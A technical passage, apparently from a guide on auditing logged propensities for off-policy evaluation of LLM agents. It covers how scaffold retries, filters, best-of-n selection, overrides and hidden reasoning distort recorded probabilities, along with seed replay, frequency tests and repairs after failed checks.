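The highest-scoring candidate may still be wrong if the true prompt isn't on the list. The reviewer should therefore run the average-weight test on the rows logged after the change, using that candidate's probabilities as the propensities.

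## Finding errors that the scaffold introduces

A recorded probability can be correct for the text the model produced but wrong as the propensity of the logged action, because the scaffold processes the text before an action is logged. The scaffold may fail to parse the text and query the model again, block the result, choose among several candidates or apply its own rule. Recomputing the text's probability can't detect the resulting errors.

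### Which probabilities reach the log

Several systems for training agents now record probabilities at the point where the scaffold (which their developers call a harness) calls the model. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends every call through a proxy, which forwards the request and stores the prompt tokens, the sampled tokens and their log-probabilities. *MOLT* (2026) describes a similar server and explains that it is needed because an agent written with a provider's software kit receives only text.

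Polar's proxy doesn't need information about how the harness manages tools or determines when to stop. It therefore stores the propensity of each string the model sampled, which may not be the propensity of the action the harness carried out.

The string's propensity is the right number for some purposes. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as part of the environment and only the model as the policy. The harness's rules then cancel in the importance weight, as a web page's responses do, if the target policy runs in the same harness and the log contains every model call. To evaluate a rule such as "always escalate", or a change to the harness itself, however, the reviewer needs the propensity of the final action.

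Du and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between the probabilities recorded during generation and those recomputed for training. This is evidence only about the model's tokens, since a filter that later changed the action would not lower the correlation. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant factor, so it would still be 1 if every recorded probability were 20% too low.

Some log-probabilities in these records don't come from the model. When Polar joins several calls into one sequence, it assigns synthetic log-probabilities (0.0 in the published example) to the text that the harness inserted and marks those tokens in a separate mask. If a reviewer scores the whole sequence with the target model and ignores the mask, the numerator of the importance weight includes the target model's probability for every inserted token, while the denominator includes a probability of 1 for each.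 If a tool returned 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −2 under the target model, this error shrinks the weight by a factor of $e^{400}$.

A harness may also hand part of a task to a subagent, which has its own conversation. Du and colleagues keep subagents' calls out of the parent's record. The parent's weight is then sufficient if the target policy would use the same subagents, but not if the new model would also replace the old one in the subagents.

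### The propensity after each operation

In the table, $p(a)$ is the model's probability of action $a$, which is what the log typically holds.

| What the scaffold does | Executed propensity of $a$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retries until the output is valid | $p(a)/Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of valid outputs | With $Z = 0.8$, 0.08 becomes 0.10 |
| Retries at most $k$ times | $p(a)(1 + f + \dots + f^k)$, where $f = 1 - Z$, plus the share of any fallback | With one retry, 0.08 becomes 0.096 |
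| Replaces blocked actions with a fallback | 0 for blocked actions; the fallback gains their probability | With escalation blocked, answering rises from 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Picks the best of $n$ samples | $F(a)^n - G(a)^n$, where $F$ is the probability of drawing an action that scores no higher than $a$, and $G$ of one that scores lower | For the top-scored action with $n = 4$, 0.3 becomes 0.76 |
| Applies a fixed rule in certain contexts | 1 for the rule's action, 0 for the others | 0.1 becomes 1 |

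The first row applies to a filter that makes the system choose again among the remaining actions, as in London and Joachims' analysis. If the filter blocks escalation, the probability of answering would rise to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The reviewer therefore has to know what the scaffold does after it blocks an action.

### Retries

Suppose the customer-service model answers with probability 0.56, looks something up with probability 0.16, escalates with probability 0.08 and produces output the scaffold cannot parse with probability 0.20. If the scaffold retries until it gets a valid output, the executed propensities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each 1.25 times the model's own. An analyst who uses 0.08 for escalation weights each escalated case by 12.5 instead of 10, and so estimates a 4% failure rate as 5%. Over a trajectory of ten such steps, the weight is too large by a factor of $1.25^{10}$, or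 about 9.3, and the analyst estimates the same 4% rate as 37%.

Most scaffolds limit the number of retries. When Xu and colleagues generated a training dataset, for example, they retried a run once if it ended in an empty output and accepted the rest. With one retry and 20% invalid outputs, the factor is 1.2, and 4% of steps fail twice. If the scaffold hands those steps to a person, the propensity of escalation is 0.136, which is the 0.096 probability that the model chooses it plus the 0.04 probability that both attempts fail.

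The factor can also differ between actions. Suppose the valid probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 for a look-up, and 0.1, but look-ups produce long outputs that time out half the time, and the client resends the request until a response arrives. On each attempt, the probability of completing a look-up is 0.1 and the probability of completing any action is 0.9, so the executed propensity of looking up is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The other two actions become more likely. *Occamy-1.0* (Accio Team, 2026) gives each turn a stable identifier so that network retries don't duplicate actions. A reviewer should check whether a resent request returns the original output or draws a new one.

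Many scaffolds add an error message before they retry, so the second attempt comes from a different distribution. If the agent always produces a valid output on the retry and escalates 30% of the time, the propensity of escalation is 0.08 from the first attempt plus 0.2 × 0.3 from the retry, or 0.14. We can't estimate the 0.3 from a step that succeeded on the first attempt, because the scaffold never ran the retry.

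It is usually easier to log each attempt as a separate step, with its own prompt, output and probability. The weight is then the product of the ratios for all attempts, including the discarded ones, and the retry rule cancels if the target policy uses the same scaffold.

If the log holds only the number of attempts, the reviewer can estimate the average valid share, $Z$. Retrying until success takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, so 12,500 attempts for 10,000 steps give $Z = 0.8$. But a single average is not enough when some requests are harder to format than others. If half the requests have 5% invalid outputs and the other half have 35%, the average is still 20%, but the correct factors are 1.05 and 1.54.

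Masking invalid tokens during generation gives different propensities from retrying, even if both methods allow the same outputs. *CollabFlow* (2026) gives an example with two valid strings, "aa" and "ba". The model's first token is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. Its second token is "a" with probability 0.1 after "a" and 0.9 after "b", so each valid string has a probability of 0.09. If the scaffold rejects invalid strings and draws again, each valid string has a propensity of 0.5. If it masks every token that would make the string invalid, the second token is always "a", and the propensities are 0.9 for "aa" and 0.1 for "ba".

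*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes the same difference for whole trajectories. Redrawing whole trajectories until one passes a validator multiplies the probability of every valid trajectory by the same factor. Masking one step at a time generally does not, because it ignores how much valid probability remains after each action. In workflows small enough to enumerate, the two distributions differed by as much as 0.97, apparently in total variation distance, which has a maximum of 1.

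Software that keeps only some finished trajectories can cause the same bias as the lost rows described earlier. Xu and colleagues' dataset contains only the 504 of 1,638 coding attempts that passed all the required tests, a selection that suits training but not evaluation. Du and colleagues similarly exclude runs that ended in an execution failure.

### Choosing the best of several samples

Some scaffolds draw several outputs, score them and use the one with the highest score. If the highest-scoring of all possible actions has a probability of 0.3 on each draw, four samples will all miss it with probability $0.7^4$, or 0.24, so its executed propensity is 0.76. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the exact probability for every other output by ranking all outputs by score and treating each sample as a random point along that ranking.

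The customer-service agent shows how much the scorer matters.

| Action | Model's probability | Scorer prefers escalating, then looking up | Scorer prefers answering, then looking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.7 | 0.240 | 0.9919 |
| Look up | 0.2 | 0.416 | 0.0080 |
| Escalate | 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.0001 |

In the last column, the scaffold escalates only if all four samples are escalations. A log of 10,000 requests would contain about one escalation, and its weight should be 10,000 instead of 10. The agent can still escalate, but the log is almost useless for evaluating escalation.

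For free text, where every output is rare, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses a continuous approximation. Best-of-n selection multiplies an output's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the probability that a fresh output would score lower. With four samples, the factor is 4 for the best outputs and 0.5 for a median-scoring output.

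The same paper gives the average log-probability gap between the executed and the original distribution as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for $n$ samples, whatever the model or scorer. With four samples, the gap is 0.64. Over ten selections, the gaps add up to 6.4, so a typical importance weight is about 580 times too large if the log contains the model's own probabilities.

These formulas require a scorer that always gives the same output the same score, so they don't apply if another model judges the candidates with some randomness or if the score depends on which other candidates are present. In those cases, the log can store all the candidates, and the analyst can multiply their ratios together. This is valid if the target policy would use the same scorer, though the product varies much more than a single ratio.

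### Overrides

Suppose the scaffold escalates every request that mentions legal action, whatever the model chose. For those requests, the propensity is 1 for escalation and 0 for every other action. If 5% of 10,000 requests trigger the rule, the log contains 500 forced escalations and 950 ordinary ones. Recording a propensity of 0.1 for all 1,450 escalations gives an average weight of 1.45 for "always escalate".

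The estimated failure rate can be further off than that, because rules often apply to unusual cases. If 20% of the legal cases fail and 4% of the others do, the true rate is 4.8%, but the estimate is 13.8%. Correcting the propensities fixes this estimate, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had answered the legal cases, because the logged policy had zero probability of answering them.

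An action forced by a scaffold rule has propensity 1 only if the rule depends on the context alone. A rule that escalates whenever the model's answer quotes a price also depends on the answer the model sampled, so it adds only the probability of such answers to the propensity of escalating. Reviewers can check the code to see whether a rule uses the model's output.

### Strings and actions

Suppose a model can write the same tool call with its arguments in either order, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The call's propensity is the sum, 0.5. *CollabFlow* notes that developers can avoid this sum by allowing only one way to write each action. The table uses invented target probabilities to compare the weight for the whole call with the string-level weights mentioned earlier.

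| | First string | Second string | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Target policy | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Importance weight | 0.33 | 3 | 1.4 |

With a single weight for the whole call, the call adds 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 to the average weight. With string weights, it adds 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 3, also 0.7. The string weights vary more, so the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

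Mixing the action and string levels causes bias. If the analyst divides the target policy's 0.7 for the call by the probability of whichever string the log contains, the call adds 1.4 to the expected average weight instead of 0.7. This mistake counts an action once for every string that can express it. For a rule such as "always escalate", the expected average weight would equal the number of strings the model can use to escalate.

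A weight for the whole call also assumes that nothing later depends on how the model wrote the call. If the original text stays in the conversation, the two versions lead to different prompts at the next step and possibly different behavior. Some scaffolds remove this difference. He and colleagues note that tool-call handlers may parse, repair and rewrite a response before returning it to the harness. If a handler rewrites both versions as the same text, the next prompt is also the same.

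The probability of a string must include the probability of the token that ends it. Suppose the model writes "escalate" with probability 0.1, then stops 60% of the time and otherwise continues with "to a manager". The action "escalate" has a propensity of 0.06. Without the final token, the log would record 0.1, which is the combined propensity of both actions.

### Reasoning text

A model that reasons before it acts first draws a reasoning text $z$ and then an action $a$. The analyst can treat the two as one string, so that the numerator and the denominator both include every reasoning token. Alternatively, the analyst can average over everything the model might have written:

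$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z) .$$

The weight for the full string is exact, but for a long reasoning text it is a product of hundreds of token ratios, so it works best when the target model's reasoning is worded similarly to the logged reasoning. A rule like "always escalate" produces no reasoning, so the averaged propensity suits it better. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) likewise defines an action's probability given a history that excludes reasoning, plans and summaries. In its standard setup, the model acts without planning, which makes that probability much easier to calculate.

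The log-probabilities an engine returns for the action give neither quantity, because they depend on the reasoning the model has just written. Suppose the reasoning favors escalation in 10% of requests, and the agent then escalates with probability 0.99. In the other 90%, it escalates with probability 0.00001. These propensities are correct if the analyst counts the reasoning as part of the context, but they leave almost no support for escalation in that 90%. A log of 10,000 requests would contain about 990 escalations from the first group, each with a weight of 1.01. There is a 91% chance that it would contain none from the second group, where each would have a weight of 100,000. In that case, the average weight for "always escalate" is about 0.1, and a failure rate of 4% is estimated as 0.4%. With the averaged propensity of about 0.1, each escalation gets a weight of about 10 and the estimate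 is correct.

If the provider hides the reasoning, the reviewer can't calculate the full string's weight or recompute the action's probability given the reasoning. Scoring the action directly after the visible prompt gives its propensity under a different policy, one that acts without reasoning. The reviewer can still estimate the averaged propensity, but only by sending the same request many times.

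An operator who expects this problem can add randomness that the scaffold controls. Suppose the scaffold keeps the model's choice 90% of the time and otherwise draws one of the three actions uniformly. If the log stores the model's choice as part of the context, that action has a propensity of 0.933 and each of the others has 0.033, regardless of the hidden reasoning. The drawback is that the scaffold replaces the model's choice with a different action in 6.7% of requests.

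### Tracing an action through the code

To find out which of these operations affected a log, the reviewer can follow one action back to the model:

1. Pick a logged action and use its request ID to find every model call that the scaffold made for that step.
2. Read the code between those calls and the action, and list every place that can discard, repair, replace or select an output.
3. Note what each decision depends on (the context, the output or the other candidates) and where the code reads the propensity that it stores.
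4. Do the same for a step that hit an error or a timeout, since such steps often run through different code.

The scaffold's components can differ between runs. The Accio Team builds some of its harnesses from interchangeable parts, including one that handles retries and recovery, and stores a fixed list of the parts with each run. Without such a list, the reviewer has to match each row to the code version that was running at the time.

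The next step is to compare the model's raw outputs with the logged actions over the whole log, which requires having kept the discarded attempts. The Accio Team excludes runs with failed token capture from training but keeps them for audit, which is good practice for any log that someone will have to approve.

| Pattern in the comparison | Likely operation |
|---|---|
| Several calls for some steps, with every output before the last one invalid or blocked | Retries |
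| The same number of calls for every step, with identical prompts | Best-of-n selection |
| Final action differs from the model's, depending on what the model chose | Filter with a fallback |
| Final action is the same for all requests of one type, whatever the model chose | Override |
| Final action without any model call | Override or stored answer that bypasses the model |

Frequency tests then show whether the recorded propensities account for these operations. For retries, the reviewer should test steps with and without them separately. If the log stores the model's own probability of 0.08 for escalation and each retry repeats the same prompt, the average weight for "always escalate" is 1.25 in both groups, because both contain only valid outputs. If the reviewer instead averages over all first attempts and gives the discarded ones a weight of zero, the average is 1. The model's probabilities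 pass that test, so the fault must be in how retries are recorded.

Now suppose the log stores the corrected value of 0.1, but an error message in the retry prompt raises the escalation rate to 30% on steps with retries. The average weight is 1 for steps without retries, 3 for steps with them and 1.4 overall. The overall average could have many causes, but splitting it by retry suggests that the retry prompt is responsible.

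Using one average valid share for all requests is an error that is harder to detect. In the example with 5% and 35% invalid outputs, dividing every probability by 0.8 gives an average weight of 1.00 for steps without retries and 1.18 for steps with them, because the harder requests need more retries.

This split uses information from after the first draw, which the earlier rule for selecting steps does not allow. It is still valid if every retry repeats the same prompt, because the number of failed attempts then does not affect which valid output comes next. If the retry prompt differs, a correct record can fail in both groups. In the earlier example, the correct propensity of 0.14 gives averages of 0.71 without retries and 2.14 with them, but 1 overall.

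## Sampling again: seed replay and comparison with fresh outputs

If the behavior policy can still run, the reviewer can sample from it again. Seed replay repeats a logged draw with the same random numbers, which should produce the logged action. In fresh sampling, the reviewer draws new actions in a logged context and compares each action's frequency with its recorded propensity.

### Replaying a draw from its seed

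Software usually makes random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Besides simpler frequency tests that need no seeds, Li and colleagues describe a replay check that they credit to Leon Bottou and others. The system logs a seed for every draw, along with the probabilities of all the actions. The reviewer resets the generator to that seed, draws from the stored probabilities and compares the result with the logged action.

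The system can draw an action by inverse sampling. It lays the actions end to end between 0 and 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the action at a random point $u$. In the customer-service log, the recorded propensities put answering between 0 and 0.7, looking up between 0.7 and 0.9, and escalating above 0.9. Suppose the seed gives $u = 0.93$. Replaying the draw with the recorded propensities produces an escalation, but the log contains a look-up because the agent sampled at a lower temperature, which moved the boundaries to 0.814 and 0.950.

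| Range of $u$ | Replay from the record | Logged action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.700 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.700 to 0.814 | Look up | Answer |
| 0.814 to 0.900 | Look up | Look up |
| 0.900 to 0.950 | Escalate | Look up |
| 0.950 to 1 | Escalate | Escalate |

The replay disagrees with the log in 16.4% of rows, so 20 rows have a 97% chance of containing at least one mismatch. Replaying from stored probabilities adds no rounding noise, so a single mismatch proves a fault. The fault could be a wrong probability, a wrong seed, a different version of the generator, a change in the order of the actions or an override after the draw. If the probabilities are wrong, the correct ones can be recovered from the same rows. In 10,000 rows, the agent answers if and only if $u$ is below about 0.814. This threshold is the executed propensity of answering, and that many rows are enough to estimate it to about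 three decimal places.

A match in one row is weak evidence, since $u = 0.5$ can select the same action under either set of propensities. Matches in many rows are much stronger evidence. If a boundary is off by 0.005, the chance of seeing no mismatch in 1,000 rows is only 0.7%.

Even a log that replays perfectly can have wrong propensities if the seeds were not random. If the operator used one seed for every request, the customer-service agent would take the same action 10,000 times and every row would match. Retries can cause a subtler problem. Suppose a filter blocks half of all escalations, the scaffold draws again with a new seed, and the log keeps only the last seed. Every row matches, but the executed propensity of escalation is 0.053 instead of 0.1. The reviewer should also check that the values of $u$ are spread evenly. In the retry example, only 5.3% of them would be above 0.9, instead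 of the expected 10%.

### Replaying a language model's output

For a language model, the reviewer usually has to get the token probabilities by rerunning the saved model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a replay method for this case. It works with the sampling rule that vLLM and most other modern engines use, which adds random noise to each token's score and picks the highest total:

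$$a = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's score, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. With Gumbel noise, this rule is equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. Because the seed determines all the noise, the reviewer can run the logged output through the model once, regenerate the noise from the seed and check whether the logged token has the highest total at each position.

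In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. The others can differ because rounding changes the scores slightly, which matters when two totals are nearly tied. Suppose the customer-service agent's scores are the logarithms of its probabilities at a temperature of 1:

| | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | −0.357 | 0.200 | −0.157 |
| Look up | −1.609 | 1.460 | −0.149 |
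| Escalate | −2.303 | 0.100 | −2.203 |

The total for looking up is higher by 0.008, so a rounding difference of 0.01 in one score can change the sampled action from looking up to answering. With these probabilities, the two highest totals are within 0.01 of each other in about 0.5% of draws.

The reviewer should score the logged tokens rather than have the model generate a new output from the seed. After one flipped token, the model continues from different text, so later mismatches are uninformative. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured such flips at temperature zero, which involves no random noise. Processing a request in a larger batch changed 0.48% of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens on a set of mathematics problems. If flips were independent, only about 9% of 500-token outputs would be unchanged.

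To distinguish rounding from real faults, Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the logged token's total falls below the winning token's. In the example, the gap would be 0.008 if the log recorded an answer and 2.05 if it recorded an escalation. They average the gaps over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compare the average with that from correct runs on acceptable hardware, which serves as the noise floor. For inverse sampling, they instead treat $u$ as slightly uncertain and calculate the probability that it falls in the logged token's interval.

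They tested three models with about a million tokens per configuration. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, detecting a wrong seed or 4-bit quantization took 100 to 500 tokens, and a few thousand were enough to detect every fault tested, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For the mixture-of-experts model, the standard score could not reliably detect that temperature error when the tolerance covered several kinds of hardware, but it could when both runs used the same hardware.

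Replay can also catch combinations of errors that the surprisal check misses. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average surprisal matched that of the correct model. Detection based on surprisal fell to near chance, but seed replay still detected the quantized model.

A successful replay is evidence that the reviewer's model, prompt and decoding settings match those used for logging. It doesn't use the recorded propensities, so the reviewer still has to compare them with the probabilities from the replay. The method requires the weights and the exact sampling code.

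Hardware affects how closely a replay can match. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable inference, reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU were bit-for-bit identical, while another GPU type gave slightly different scores. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs produced different tokens despite a fixed seed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) attributes such differences on a single GPU type to batching and scheduling.

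Speculative decoding complicates replay further. To speed up generation, a small model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes vLLM's version, which uses the request's seed and the token's position to decide whether to accept each proposal. If speculative decoding works correctly, each token's propensity is still the main model's probability, but the replay must also include the small model's proposals. Karvonen and colleagues did not test replay with speculative decoding.

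### Counting fresh actions

Without seeds, the reviewer can submit a logged context many times and count the actions. Suppose the recorded propensity for escalation is 0.1 and the agent escalates in 10 of 200 fresh draws. The expected count is 20, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$, or 4.2, so the result is about 2.4 standard deviations low. If the record were correct, 10 or fewer escalations would occur about 0.8% of the time. That is suspicious for one context, but in a check of 50 contexts there is a one-in-three chance of at least one shortfall this unlikely even if every record is correct.

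The draws must go through the whole behavior policy, including its retries and filters, but the reviewer should stop the scaffold before it carries out the action. Otherwise 200 draws could create 200 support tickets. For a step in the middle of a trajectory, the reviewer can submit the stored prompt for that step, including the earlier tool results.

A random sample of contexts shows the typical error. The reviewer should add contexts with large importance weights and some from each request type and software version. The reviewer can choose a context because the agent took a rare action there, since a correct propensity applies equally to new draws, but must leave the logged action out of the count.

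Let $k_c$ be the number of escalations in $n_c$ fresh draws from context $c$, where the recorded propensity is $p_c$. The reviewer can pool the contexts in two ways:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_c (k_c-n_c p_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_c n_c p_c(1-p_c)}}, \qquad X^2=\sum_c \frac{(k_c-n_c p_c)^2}{n_c p_c(1-p_c)} .$$

$Z$ detects errors that mostly go in one direction. $X^2$ detects errors in either direction and should be close to the number of contexts if the record is correct. In the refund example, the executed propensities are 0.05 and 0.15 instead of the recorded 0.1. With 50 draws for each of 20 refund requests and 20 other requests, these errors cancel in $Z$, so its expected value is zero. The expected value of $X^2$ is about 94 instead of 40, a gap of almost six standard deviations. Unlike splitting the log by request type, the $X^2$ test finds the error even if the reviewer doesn't suspect refunds.

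*AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar idea to hosted agents. It compares how often a suspect service and a trusted one choose each tool by summing the squared differences in frequency. This sum gives little weight to rare actions, so a chi-squared test, which divides each squared difference by the recorded propensity, is better for checking small propensities. In the temperature example, escalation accounts for 13% of the sum without this division and 39% with it.

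To detect a relative error $h$ in a recorded propensity $p$ at three standard errors, the reviewer needs about $9(1-p)/(ph^2)$ draws in total. Detecting a halved propensity takes about 320 draws at a recorded 0.1 and 3,600 at 0.01, the same as for the calibration bins. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a September 2026 price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, with 3,000-token prompts and 100-token outputs, the 2,000 draws in the refund example would cost about $14 and the 3,600 draws for the rarer action about $25. Checking that action separately in 100 contexts would cost about $2,500.

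### Comparing long outputs

When outputs are too long to compare by counting repeats, the reviewer can test whether logged and fresh outputs come from the same distribution. This can show whether the system being sampled behaves like the one that produced the log, but it doesn't test the recorded propensities directly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. It measures the similarity of two outputs to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

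$$\text{similarity within sample 1} + \text{similarity within sample 2} - 2 \times \text{similarity between them},$$

where each term is an average over pairs of outputs. If two outputs agree in 12 positions on average within either sample but in only 9 across samples, the statistic is 6. To judge whether chance could explain this, the reviewer shuffles the outputs between the samples many times and recalculates it.

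Gao and colleagues had models continue Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens, using 25 prompts. With about 10 outputs per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. The researchers also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

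Most agent logs have only one output per context, so the reviewer can't calculate similarity within the logged sample. The reviewer can instead draw 19 fresh outputs for each context, add the logged one, and find which of the 20 is least like the others. If nothing has changed, it will be the logged output in about 1 context in 20. That would be about 10 of 200 contexts, and 30 would be strong evidence of a difference. Karvonen and colleagues describe a related test that uses a local model's token probabilities to compare one output from a hosted model with, typically, 100 from the local copy.

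### Hosted models

When the weights are unavailable, cheap tests can show whether a hosted model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and compare the average log-probabilities of the first output token. On their benchmark of small changes, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

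*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost tied at temperature zero. These near-ties cause trouble in seed replay, but they are useful here because a tiny change in the model can make it output the same one of the two tokens every time. Each check sends five prompts three times each. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, and the provider's public changelog confirmed one of them.

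Miao and colleagues ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. They send each of five such prompts 50 times and use a chi-squared test to compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers to the same prompt. To combine the five p-values, they average $\tan[\pi(0.5 - p_j)]$, which lets one very small p-value largely determine the result. For example, values of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 combine to about 0.005.

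For the four models in the cost analysis, a check cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over genuine and substituted models. But the same model could also fail the check if its system prompt or decoding settings changed. Such a failure is a false alarm in a model identity audit, but it can be a useful warning in a propensity check because these changes also alter the behavior policy.

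These tests use their own prompts, so passing them doesn't show that the agent's prompt and scaffold stayed the same. They also can't verify that a recorded propensity was correct when it was logged. The reviewer still needs fresh draws from logged contexts to check that.

### When the system has changed since logging

Fresh samples come from the system as it is now, so they are evidence about the log only if nothing relevant has changed since logging. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues found for Fireworks endpoints, the chance of at least one change within a month of logging is 17%.

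A change in the policy can make fresh draws contradict correct propensities or agree with wrong ones. In the earlier example, a new prompt cut the probability of escalation from 0.10 to 0.04 halfway through the log. Fresh draws give 0.04, which contradicts the correct value of 0.10 in the older rows. If someone had filled the whole column with 0.04 afterwards, the fresh draws would agree with it, even though it is wrong for the older half of the log.

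The operator can avoid this by sampling during logging. For example, the system could draw 20 extra actions for 1% of 10,000 requests, immediately after the real action, and store the counts without carrying the extra actions out. That gives 2,000 draws from the behavior policy as it was at the time. For a hosted model, the operator should also store the answers to a set of change-detection prompts at the start and repeat the prompts regularly.

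If nobody took such samples, the reviewer should compare fresh actions with the logged ones before comparing either with the recorded propensities. Suppose 1,000 logged contexts from before the prompt change contain 100 escalations, and one fresh draw per context gives 40. The system has changed, so the fresh draws can't be used to reject the recorded propensities.

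## Deciding what to do when a check fails, and what a pass allows

After a failed check, the reviewer can recompute the propensities with the right settings, drop the affected rows, estimate the propensities from the data, widen the final bound or collect a new log. Each option is sound only under certain conditions, and the pattern of check results usually rules some out.

### The order of the checks

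The cheapest checks come first, because a fault that they find can make the expensive ones meaningless.

1. Validate the file and compare its rows with an outside count.
2. Read the code that wrote the propensity column, and list everything that happens between the model's scores and the final action.
3. Run the count, calibration and average-weight tests, including one for the target policy itself.
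4. Recompute the probabilities of a sample of rows from the saved model.
5. Replay draws from their seeds, or draw fresh actions from the running system.

When a check fails, the reviewer should find the cause before starting the next step. The reviewer should keep checking even after a pass, because count checks miss errors that cancel out, and recomputing the propensities misses errors that are also in the logged values.

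| Frequency tests | Recomputation | Likely situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Gap beyond noise | Wrong settings, prompt or model in the record | Recompute every affected row and repeat the tests |
| Fail | Match | Both calculations omit the same step, often one in the scaffold | Trace the step, then recompute, or drop the slice if the log lacks the data |
| Average weight below 1, but action counts match | Match | Missing support | Keep the propensities, and evaluate only policies that the log covers |
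| Pass | Gap beyond noise | Recomputation probably wrong | Keep the record if the recomputed policy also has an average weight of 1 |
| Pass, with wide intervals | Impossible | Undecided | Widen the bound if other evidence limits the error, otherwise collect more data |
| Pass, with narrow intervals | Match | No fault larger than the tolerance in the averages tested | Approve the log for the target policies tested |

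### Recomputing the record

Recomputing the propensities is the best repair if the reviewer knows the cause and the log holds the exact tokens, settings and model version. In the customer-service log, recomputing at a temperature of 0.7 corrects the estimate for "always escalate". The reviewer should correct every row that the cause affected, including those that looked fine. Someone who tries enough settings will eventually find one that passes by chance, so the final tests need rows that were not used in the search.

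The corrected propensity must be the probability the sampling engine used, because that probability determined how often the action entered the log. Suppose the engine drew a token with probability 0.02 and a training program gives the same token 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 instead of 0.02 makes the weight twice as large as it should be, however precise the training program's arithmetic is.

This error can also depend on the outcome, in which case it does not average out when estimating a failure rate. In the VeXact study, using the trainer's probabilities in the denominator shifted the training loss more for outputs that scored below average than for those that scored above.

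The numerator should come from the engine that will run the target policy. One VeXact run had vLLM's probabilities in the denominator but the trainer's in the numerator, and its reward still fell to about 0.4. According to the study, the updates exploited quirks of the trainer's arithmetic and did not improve the policy that vLLM ran. If the original engine no longer exists, another engine's probabilities are an approximation, and the final bound must allow for the difference.

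### Dropping rows

Dropping data from a faulty period, server or software version is sound if the rule for what to drop uses only information from before each action was drawn. The reviewer should take the dates of the fault from a record of its cause, such as a deployment record. Dropping the days that fail the frequency test removes days with unusual actions, including some days that were unusual only by chance.

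The remaining rows must also represent the requests of interest. Suppose half of all requests concern refunds, and escalated refund requests fail 6% of the time while other escalations fail 2% of the time. The true failure rate of "always escalate" is 4%. If refund requests make up only 20% of the remaining rows because the faulty server handled most of them, the estimate is 2.8%. Weighting the two request types equally brings it back to 4%. If no rows remain for a request type, the estimate applies only to the other types. Saco similarly requires analysts to redefine what they are estimating if they drop units because of their propensities.

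Dropping rows by outcome creates a new bias, even if every remaining propensity is correct. Suppose a reviewer removes all trajectories with damaged records, which include half of the failures and 5% of the successes. A true failure rate of 4% becomes

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.5}{0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 0.95} \approx 2.1\% .$$

Deleting the rows with the largest log-probability gaps may delete mostly failures, even if the deletion rule doesn't mention the outcome, because failed trajectories are often longer and longer trajectories accumulate larger gaps. A reviewer estimating a failure rate from a log should therefore not first apply the training filters that Yingru Li describes.

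*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* proves that estimates stay unbiased when the missingness is ignorable but can become biased when it is informative, as in this example. The paper corrects for this by weighting the surviving data by the inverse of their probability of surviving. This is simple when the operator chose that probability, as in deliberate subsampling. After a crash, the operator has to estimate it, which requires assumptions about the lost rows.

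### Estimating propensities from the data

If the original probabilities are lost, the reviewer can estimate them by fitting a model that predicts the logged action from the context. This is sound when the agent has few actions, each occurs often, and the log contains everything that influenced the choice. The frequency tests can't confirm the last condition when the propensities were fitted to the same log.

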